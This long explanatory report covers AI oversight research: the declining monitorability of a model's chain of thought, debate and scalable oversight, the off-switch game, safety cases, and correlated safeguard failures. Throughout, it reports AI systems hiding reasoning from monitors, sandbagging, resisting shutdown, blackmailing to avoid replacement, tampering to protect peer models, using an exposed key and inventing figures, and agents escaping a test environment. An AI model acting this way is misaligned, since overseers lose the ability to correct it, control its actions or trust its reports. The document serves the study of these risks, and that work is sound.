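Early results were encouraging. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model grade whether a person could follow the reasoning of several frontier models, and whether that reasoning included everything needed to reach the answer. The frontier models scored highly, but the method does not test models that are trying to evade monitoring. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concluded that a safety case would also need evidence that a model could not cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning.

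### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both reasons for optimism had weakened. Astra can do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without written reasoning, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on maths problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra also tends to write down less of its reasoning, and its shorter chains of thought often leave out the evidence a monitor needs.

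Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI gave models problems and instructed them to write their chain of thought in a certain way, such as using only lower-case letters. Among chains of similar length, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 percent of cases, Sol in 16.1 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7 percent. A model that can do this may also be able to leave out whatever would incriminate it. In one test, Astra's reasoning became less revealing when the model learned that a monitor was reading it, though nobody had asked it to hide anything.

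OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the chain of thought directly, and that changes in the network's design are not the cause. Developers can apparently avoid two of the dangers Korbak and colleagues list and still lose much of the benefit. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results, but OpenAI is still investigating why.

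The loss is only partial. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could not hide its reasoning from monitors when a task was hard enough to require writing it out. OpenAI infers that Astra cannot conceal complex plans inside ordinary-looking text, but *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* calls that conclusion unjustified. Monitors that also saw Astra's actions caught nearly all of the sabotage in several tests. They did much worse with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where the actions look the same as an honest failure and only the motive differs. This gap is serious because developers inspect a model's reasoning to learn its motives.

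Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to misbehave or to evade the monitor, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. Still, the company says that another decline or two like this would make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't rely only on the chain of thought.

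### Is interpretability the only route to a model's motives?

Some researchers have long argued that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, because a sufficiently clever AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its own internal processing seems much harder. Nanda used to believe this. He wrote his post as a reply to an essay by Dario Amodei, then added a correction saying that Amodei had made a weaker claim. Amodei argues that looking inside models might let developers find out what dangerous knowledge the models have and systematically block attempts to extract it.

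Nanda now thinks the argument is unfair, because it holds tests of behaviour to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers usually have no known answer to check the results against. He doubts that any current line of research will produce safeguards for superintelligence that are highly reliable, which he loosely defines as having a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. In the meantime, he wants developers to combine many imperfect methods, in the hope that the methods fail in different cases.

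His team has acted on this view. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he describes giving up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models in favour of methods that researchers can test on practical safety problems.

The auditing experiments mostly support Nanda, since prompting found more planted behaviours than interpretability did. But a commenter on his post suggests that this may not carry over to real products, because companies put far more effort into making a chatbot sound friendly than researchers do with their test models. A real model's words may therefore reveal less about it, and its activations may be more informative by comparison. Nanda also suggested that monitoring the chain of thought was an easier way to make progress. That was reasonable in May 2025 but looks less promising after Astra. Developers will probably need interpretability more than he expected,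 but that does not make it more reliable.

Another commenter points out that detection solves only part of the problem. A company that found signs of deception in a model's activations would still have to convince others that the signs were real, perhaps while rivals were releasing similar models. If it decided to use the model anyway, it would need a way to get safe work from a system it had good reason to distrust.

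## Can people oversee systems more capable than themselves?

A company that wants safe work from an AI system it distrusts has to check that work. A manager can usually tell whether an assistant's spreadsheet adds up. But if an AI system rewrites a million lines of code or proposes a new vaccine, the people responsible may not be able to do the work themselves or follow how the system did it. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that would let people supervise such a system anyway.

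Most of these methods rely on checking being easier than doing. A hard sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. It is less clear that this holds for the work of advanced AI, and people have a poor record of checking much simpler systems.

### How well people review automated decisions

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents that rely on people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress that officials can overrule the algorithm, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green concluded that people mostly cannot provide the protection these policies promise.

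One reason human oversight can fail is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and scrutinise its output less. People fail to act because the system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. People also make poor decisions when they overrule algorithms. American judges often reject recommendations to release defendants, which has pushed up detention rates.

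An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, shows how much wrong suggestions can mislead experts who believe they come from an AI. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The suggestions were wrong unusually often and the product did not exist, so these figures do not carry over directly to hospitals.

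Training does not seem to solve the problem. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports a trial in which doctors who were trained to use AI and free to reject its advice scored 14 percentage points below a control group's 84.9 percent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some contrary evidence. Researchers could barely distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessments from those of doctors who had not, which suggests that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot.

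Green thinks the underlying problem is that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's can help, but it helps little if they could not do the task at all. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more when an AI system's output is harder to verify. None of the systems in these studies was trying to deceive anyone. A scheming system could choose the errors its reviewers were most likely to miss.

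Green would require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. By that standard, developers of frontier AI need a method of oversight they can test.

### Debate, step by step

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The argument narrows to a much smaller point, and the judge only has to decide that point, even if they couldn't answer the original question themselves.

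Suppose one system reports the total of a company's 1,024 invoices, and a second system says the total is wrong.

1. The first system splits the invoices into two halves and states a total for each. The judge checks that the two figures add up to the original total.
2. The second system picks the half whose figure it says is wrong.
3. The first system splits that half in two, and they continue in the same way.
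4. After ten rounds one invoice is left, and the judge reads it.

If the original total is wrong, the figure for at least one half must be wrong too, so an honest critic can trace the error to a single invoice. If the total is right, an honest first system can give correct figures at every step, and its figure for the last invoice will match the invoice itself. The judge has done ten additions and read one invoice, and a million invoices would take only 20 rounds.

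Irving and his co-authors proved a general result of this kind for a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows moderately with the length of the question. Given a single system's answer, such a judge can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof. Two perfect debaters let the judge settle any question in PSPACE, which is almost certainly a much larger class. PSPACE includes questions such as which side wins certain board games with best play, where the full analysis may be far too long to write down.

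Early experiments with debate were fairly encouraging. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they could not read. They got 88 percent right after seeing two AI models debate, compared with 60 percent without help. But the debaters' advantage was that they could read the stories. Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested judges that had the same information as the debaters but were less capable, which is closer to the situation people would face with a superhuman system. In those tests, debate had mixed results compared with asking the judge directly.

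### Arguments too tangled to refute

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a serious weakness when that power is limited, the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number has factors, but neither can find them. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. The critic knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which, and so loses the debate. Arguments like this arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

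Their solution is to have the critic, called the estimator, give probabilities instead of picking a claim to attack. In a simplified version of the example, where exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and nobody can do better than guess which, the estimator says that each claim is 90 percent likely to be true but that they cannot all be true. The other debater, the prover, must choose a claim and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover is rewarded only for identifying a real error. Since it cannot find the factor either, it has no reliable way to win.

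Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. For an honest prover to win as well, several things must hold:

- The honest prover can answer every smaller question into which it divides the problem.
- Human judgement is right about the small claims at the end.
- Each claim divides into only a few smaller ones, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number.
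- The argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the smaller claims have only a small effect on the conclusion.

The number ρ measures an argument's stability. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of these favorable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. The method may reject a correct argument because it is too unstable, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

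These conditions are demanding. The theorem guarantees a reward for honesty of only 1/ρ^(d+1) after d levels of division. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, that is about one four-millionth, which a developer might struggle to detect in training. The accuracy guarantee is also an average over a range of questions, so a system could still lie about the most important one. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem. Debate would still need testing in practice before anyone used it in a safety case.

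### Measuring the gap between overseer and overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the overseen system pulls ahead. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They then rated the models with Elo scores, as chess federations rate players. An overseer with score G beats an opponent with score H with probability

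p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Each model had a score for each role in each game, and a general score based on which of two models' answers people prefer. If two models' general scores differ by 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. Engels and colleagues used the trends in each game to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseer's general score were 400 points lower than that of the model it oversees.

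| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, identify the one secret killer by discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping in a narrated simulation | 9.4% |

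Debate appears to work best, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The estimates assume the best number of intermediate overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model. Success generally falls as the capability gap between the overseer and the system widens.

The trends are more hopeful. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code the opponents gained more, mainly because stronger models more often wrote malicious code that worked, not because they hid it better. Developers may be able to choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer. Still, the games were simple, and the models were told to deceive and are all well behind today's frontier. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the capability gap matters than of how often real oversight would fail.

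### The off-switch game

People who cannot judge what a system is doing might still be able to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when a robot would let them. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, so that the human can switch it off.

Suppose the robot estimates an 80 percent chance that its plan is worth +10 to the human and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human stops the bad plan. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

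This reason weakens when the human makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the general formula. In the example, if the human chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot does better by ignoring the human once e exceeds one third. If the robot is 99 percent sure that its plan is good, that threshold falls to about 2 percent. A more capable system would probably be surer of itself and find people's judgement less useful, so the incentive to wait may disappear in the systems where people need it most.

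The game also assumes that the robot cares about what the human wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the game to longer interactions, and the system's incentive to defer comes from rewards it has learned. But developers then have to get those rewards right.

### Why a system might resist

A system whose goals differ from those of its overseers may resist being shut down, because continuing to run helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave a formal version of this argument in 2024. Suppose an agent prefers the outcome it expects from continuing to run over the one it expects from shutting down, and does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the off switch. Under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, it will reliably try to stop people from using the switch.

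In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this does not show that people would struggle to shut down a system about to cause a catastrophe. An agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and a catastrophe would frustrate a lot of them. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong. An agent can prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop when asked, just as a dog may want to eat something and still drop it on command.

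These are fair objections to the claim that resistance is likely. They are less useful for assurance, because they depend on the agent caring about people's wishes, which a developer would have to show.

Another approach is to train agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter life. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this in 2026 with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Thorstad points out that this neutrality can make an agent perform worse. If pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five, an ordinary agent learns to press it and collects more coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it misses.

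### What the shutdown experiments found

Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that three of the most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Even when Palisade said the instruction overrode all others, Grok 4 resisted 2 percent of the time.

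Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, blamed unclear instructions for models' failure to shut down. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately complied in only 7 percent of runs. With advance warning, it complied in 84 percent. When the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority and explained how to do it, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. Compliance stayed at 100 percent when the model learned that a newer model would replace it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the model was trying to finish its task, and that the test provided little evidence of a drive to survive.

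A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post replied that people have long feared AI would resist shutdown for exactly this reason, to finish a task. An instruction about shutdown deals with one case, but other unwanted actions would also help a model finish its tasks, and nobody can list them all. One of the researchers answered that models which reliably obey limits stated in plain language are much safer than models with lasting goals of their own. Another commenter pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which most models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement, even when they had no assigned goal and their successor shared their priorities. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation fits the maths test well but accounts less easily for the blackmail result.

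None of these experiments put a model in a position to do serious harm, and Gemini often treated the shutdown warning as possibly part of a puzzle. The experiments show that some models will resist shutdown to complete a task, and that clear instructions usually prevent this. Like other tests of behaviour, they provide little evidence about how a scheming model would act.

### When AI systems supervise one another

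People already lack the time to read everything that AI agents produce, so developers use other models as monitors. One plan for overseeing more capable systems is a chain in which people check a weak model, that model checks a slightly stronger one, and so on up to a system far beyond human ability. Engels and colleagues model this as a series of steps that must all succeed. If each of ten steps works 95 percent of the time, the whole chain works only about 60 percent of the time. For the chain to work 99 percent of the time, each step would have to work about 99.9 percent of the time.

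The risk also builds up over time. If each new generation of AI brings an independent probability p of permanently losing control, and generations arrive every τ years, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after

τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p) years.

With a new generation every six months, that is about 34 years at a 1 percent risk and a little over three years at a 10 percent risk.

A supervisor also has to report what it finds. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models on tasks that could lead to another model being shut down. All eight sometimes protected the other model without being told to, for example by deliberately introducing errors or tampering with the shutdown process. In some conditions the rate reached 99 percent. The researchers warned that AI supervisors might be reluctant to flag failures or recommend shutdown (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch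 just got harder to find*). The scenarios were simulations involving a fictional company (Toback, 2026, *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*). The models may have been imitating human loyalty, but a supervisor that fails to report a problem is dangerous whatever the reason.

A chain of models, each checking a stronger one, can be trusted only if every model can recognise bad aims in the next and reports them honestly. Each model's blind spots must also differ from those of the model it checks, which is doubtful when both come from the same developer and similar training data. A single failure can make all later checks unreliable, because a scheming model that passes inspection then inspects the next model. Developers can test a supervisor on models with planted faults but, as with audits for hidden aims, the supervisor may still miss faults that arise naturally.

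Mathematical proofs do not need such a chain, because a simple program can check them. Nobody has a similar program for deciding whether to give a new model control over training its successor, so people would have to make that decision themselves or trust another model's advice.

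## How do safety cases combine incomplete evidence?

People deciding whether to let a new model control the training of its successor might have a proof about the software that confines the model, thousands of passed tests, an audit of its activations and a few months of monitoring records. None of these would settle the matter. A safety case has to explain why they are enough together, and a good one also records what gaps remain.

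### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular thing, such as "this model cannot break into the company's payroll system". Evidence is anything that establishes facts, such as a record of 500 failed attempts to break in. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and here it would have to explain why a model that failed 500 times in a test would also fail against the real system.

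A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. It can contradict the claim, as when another team reports that the model did break in. It can cast doubt on the evidence, for example if somebody deleted the records of some attempts. It can also be a reason why accurate evidence doesn't support the claim, such as the testers having attacked an out-of-date copy of the payroll system. The people writing the case should look for defeaters and either answer each one with more evidence or record it as a remaining doubt.

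Writers of safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published template that places evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. A reader could check that the tests took place, but would have to guess why passing them shows that the system is safe.

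Safety cases began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted them later, including offshore oil and gas, under regulations introduced in 1992 after the explosion that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform. The regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that its plant meets it, so nobody has to write detailed rules for every design. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram showing which evidence supports each claim.

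This flexibility is attractive for AI because nobody yet knows what the detailed rules should be. But a traditional safety case relies on a design that engineers specified in advance. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's capabilities only after training it, and that evaluators often have no right answer to score it against. A supplier may also change a model without notifying the companies that build on it. A safety case for AI can therefore go out of date quickly, and sometimes it can support only the claim that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces.

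### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for a system's safety into four types. The developer could argue that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe (inability), that the safeguards around it would prevent a catastrophe even if it tried to cause one (control), or that it could cause a catastrophe but would not (trustworthiness). The fourth type, deference, is for systems so much more capable than people that the developer can no longer judge the evidence, so the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

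The first three types correspond to three of the five claims about takeover: that the system could not take over, that people could stop it, and that it would not try. Deference is a way of deciding whether those claims are true, and the developer would first need a trustworthiness argument for the advisers. None of the four types deals directly with the aims of the people in charge or with what other developers build.

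Developers need different arguments as their systems improve. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), written with the UK institute, METR and others, emphasized two inability arguments, one that a model cannot scheme and another that it cannot do serious harm by scheming. In October 2026 Apollo Research published a list of four claims that every safety case about scheming must make. Inability no longer seems to be among them, judging by the four claims Apollo will now assess at OpenAI.

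### Apollo's four claims at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and Apollo is sending six people to work inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the claims they will assess. All four claims are about "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. Nobody has published the finished safety case, so the evidence and defeaters below are what a careful reviewer would probably look for.

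| Claim | Evidence it needs | Likeliest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | The training tasks, the programs that scored them, and samples of what the model did to earn its rewards | The scoring programs failed to notice subversion and so rewarded it |
| Strong tests do not elicit it | Varied, realistic tests by people and AI systems that try hard to provoke it | The model recognised the tests |
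| Models have not attempted it in internal use | Complete, tamper-proof records, and a monitor whose miss rate somebody has measured | The monitor missed it, or the model had no good opportunity |
| Reasoning behind it would be detectable | Trials in which models attempt subversion and monitors try to notice | The model can plan without writing the plan down |

Apollo should get much of the evidence about training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists code, datasets, and the results of training runs, including rewards and any available reasoning. Apollo will also be able to question intermediate versions of the models. Six people can read only a tiny part of what a frontier training run produces, so they will have to sample it or search it with AI tools, and either method could miss rare cases where bad behaviour was rewarded.

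Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly added instructions for its future iterations on how to conceal mistakes and unusual behaviour. This does not prove that training rewarded concealment, but it gives some reason to suspect it did, and anyone claiming otherwise would have to explain where the behaviour came from. For a later model, they would have to show what had changed.

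OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study with Apollo, illustrates the difficulty with tests. The researchers trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. They counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The rate fell with training from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

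Those figures would be weaker evidence in a safety case if some of the improvement came from models noticing that they were being tested, which may have happened. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions rose when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, and fell when they added such remarks. The researchers also gave one model a hidden goal of sabotaging a future model. Safety training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought it back. In another experiment, further training that focused only on performance made deception more common again, so evidence about an early version of a model may not hold for the version that a company releases.

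Internal use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work on a problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every internal deployment in which a frontier model uses tools. Records from before that change are presumably less complete, so they are weaker evidence that something never happened.

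The claim about internal use also depends on what counts as subversion. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a model used somebody's exposed access key without permission to look for earnings figures, failed to find them, and presented invented figures as if they came from a legitimate source. Another agent needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. A reviewer could reasonably describe each incident as deception or as careless eagerness to finish a task. Whoever writes the safety case can therefore make the claim true by choosing a narrow definition after seeing the records.

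The claim about detectable reasoning has been getting harder to defend, because GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is much less useful to monitors than its predecessor's. The 2025 study had already found models using odd terms in their reasoning that outsiders could not interpret. If the reasoning stops being informative, the other three claims lose support too, because reviewers also read it to judge whether a model was hiding something during training, whether it recognized a test, and whether a strange action in internal use was an accident.

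All four claims could also be true of a model that helps its operator seize power. If a company's leaders had given a model a secret loyalty to themselves, it would be carrying out its developers' intentions, so nothing it did for them would count as subversion.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each misses 10 percent of attempts at subversion. If they fail independently, all three miss an attempt 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

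Now suppose that one common cause, such as a model planning without writing anything down, defeats all three safeguards in 5 percent of cases. Each safeguard still misses 10 percent overall, so its miss rate q in the remaining 95 percent of cases has to satisfy

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10,

which gives q ≈ 0.053. The chance that all three fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5 percent. That is 50 times the figure for independent safeguards, even though each safeguard would have exactly the same score as before if engineers tested it separately.

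Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change the result, because the common cause would defeat that one too. Halving the common-cause failures would reduce joint failures to about 2.5 percent. Nuclear engineers use β for the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In this example β is one half, which is high. But even if β were a tenth, all three safeguards would fail together in about 1.1 percent of cases, roughly ten times the rate if their failures were independent.

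The same arithmetic applies to evidence. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10 percent suspicion that a model is subversive, and three checks that each miss 10 percent of subversive models all come back clean. If the checks are independent, the suspicion should fall to about 1 in 9,000. With the 5 percent common cause, it should fall only to about 1 in 180. (Both figures assume that the checks never accuse an innocent model.)

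Shared doubts have the opposite effect when a conclusion needs several claims to all be true. If a reviewer is 90 percent sure of each of Apollo's four claims and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If the only doubt is a shared one that would make all four false together, the chance is 90 percent. A safety case therefore has to state whether the system is safe if any one of its claims holds, or only if they all do.

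OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm or raise an alarm. This works best when the layers have different weaknesses. For example, disconnecting a computer cluster from the internet may still work when a monitor that reads the model's reasoning fails, because it doesn't depend on that reasoning. An alignment test and a monitor that both rely on the chain of thought share many more weaknesses. Tests with planted examples may also leave out a problem that would make every layer fail at once.

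### What developers and researchers have written

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are similar to safety cases. In a 2025 pilot, it examined whether its models might sabotage work inside an organisation in ways that made a later catastrophe more likely. The company judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. It reached this judgement by combining moderate confidence that Claude Opus 4 lacked consistent dangerous goals with moderate confidence that the model could not carry out complicated sabotage without somebody noticing. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall level of risk, but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. Anthropic made risk reports a regular part of its safety policy in February 2026.

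A safety case argues that a system is safe enough, whereas a risk report can conclude that the risk is high. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks developers should publish risk reports instead, partly because he believes safety cases have bad "epistemic effects". A team that sets out to show that a model is safe has a reason to stop looking for problems once its argument seems good enough. Anthropic's use of risk reports avoids some of that pressure, though the company still decides whether to release the model.

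OpenAI has started with training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives many of the details:

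- Developers should not reward models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and should check training data with both AI agents and people.
- They should track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning.
- Developers should keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

Several of these guidelines address defeaters to Apollo's claims. For example, tamper-proof transcripts make evidence of subversion harder to lose. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

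They also cover who decides. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The managers in charge of a run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take it seriously. But they presumably also want the run to continue, so the vetoes are more useful if some of the reviewers do not depend on its success.

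By November, OpenAI said it was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage. It added that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves it unclear when the group must do so. Earlier, in August, the company had kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to study how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Evidence from a smaller run supports a claim about a larger one only if nothing important changes with size, so the possibility that something does is a defeater the safety case would have to answer.

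Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried a different approach in 2025 and wrote the argument before they had the evidence. Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debate, and the case then depends on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
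3. It will not become much less honest while people use it.
4. Its work can tolerate some errors.

Inferring that an agent is honest because it debates well relies on theorems with demanding conditions, and on the agent not having held back during training. The claim about errors is easier to defend for a long research project, where one false result among hundreds may do little damage, than for a single decision about whether to publish a model's weights. The institute's researchers presented these as problems to solve and did not claim that any existing system met the conditions. A sketch of this kind cannot justify releasing a model, but researchers can use it to identify the results they would need.

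### Paper safety and the Nimrod

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the most likely cause of the fire, leaking fuel reaching a very hot pipe. The type had flown for over 30 years, and the people responsible had assumed it was safe, so writing the case became a matter of completing the documents. The independent adviser also failed to check the work properly.

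Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm what their authors already believe. They think safety cases for AI could become paper safety too, because most of the research concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. In such a case, the developer tests the model, finds nothing serious and argues that it is safe. They write that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that tests such as firing birds at an engine are one of many steps. They would start a safety case before training, log every hazard and who must deal with it, and continue until the developer retires the system. They also note that none of the AI safety-case work they surveyed had been formally peer reviewed.

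Supporters of the AI work have some answers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, covers decisions to develop a system as well as to deploy it, and counts design, training and fine-tuning as development. Clymer and colleagues say that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training, which are the subject of OpenAI's guidelines. Lee and colleagues give a more basic reason for relying on late evidence. If nobody can know what a model will be able to do until after training, careful planning cannot replace examining the result.

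Both sides seem partly right. A developer has to test the finished model, but a record of which behaviour the developer rewarded in training, and why, is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Apollo also needs that record to support its claim about training. Feakins and colleagues also want to keep safety cases. They reply to Greenblatt that a proper case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development.

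The Nimrod's safety case failed mainly because the people producing it assumed the aircraft was safe. Better procedures alone would not have saved the aircraft, because people who make that assumption can fill in a hazard log carelessly too. A developer whose last ten models caused no disaster could easily assume that the next one is safe.

British safety law requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they may stop only when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest this principle for AI because multiplying even a tiny probability by the harm of an existential catastrophe seems to give an infinite risk. But if the harm really has no limit, no precaution is too expensive, so developers could not use the principle to decide when to stop either, and somebody would still have to set a limit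 on the probability.

The Nimrod inquiry proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", to remind authors that they were describing dangers. Feakins and colleagues say that the Ministry of Defence and others considered the idea and rejected it. Clymer and colleagues instead suggest that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that this misuses the original proposal, but using both could still help with AI. A developer that has spent billions on a model has a strong incentive to overlook defeaters. To counter this, it could pay a separate team to write the best argument that the model is unsafe, and give both documents to the people who can stop the release.

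## How have developers' assurances held up so far?

If OpenAI had written a safety case for its cybersecurity tests in early July 2026, its main claim would probably have been that the agents could not leave their test environment. OpenAI needed that claim to be true because it had turned off safeguards against cyberattacks so the tests would show the models' full ability. The tests restarted on 7 July after a security repair. By 11 July, agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

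### Two months of warnings

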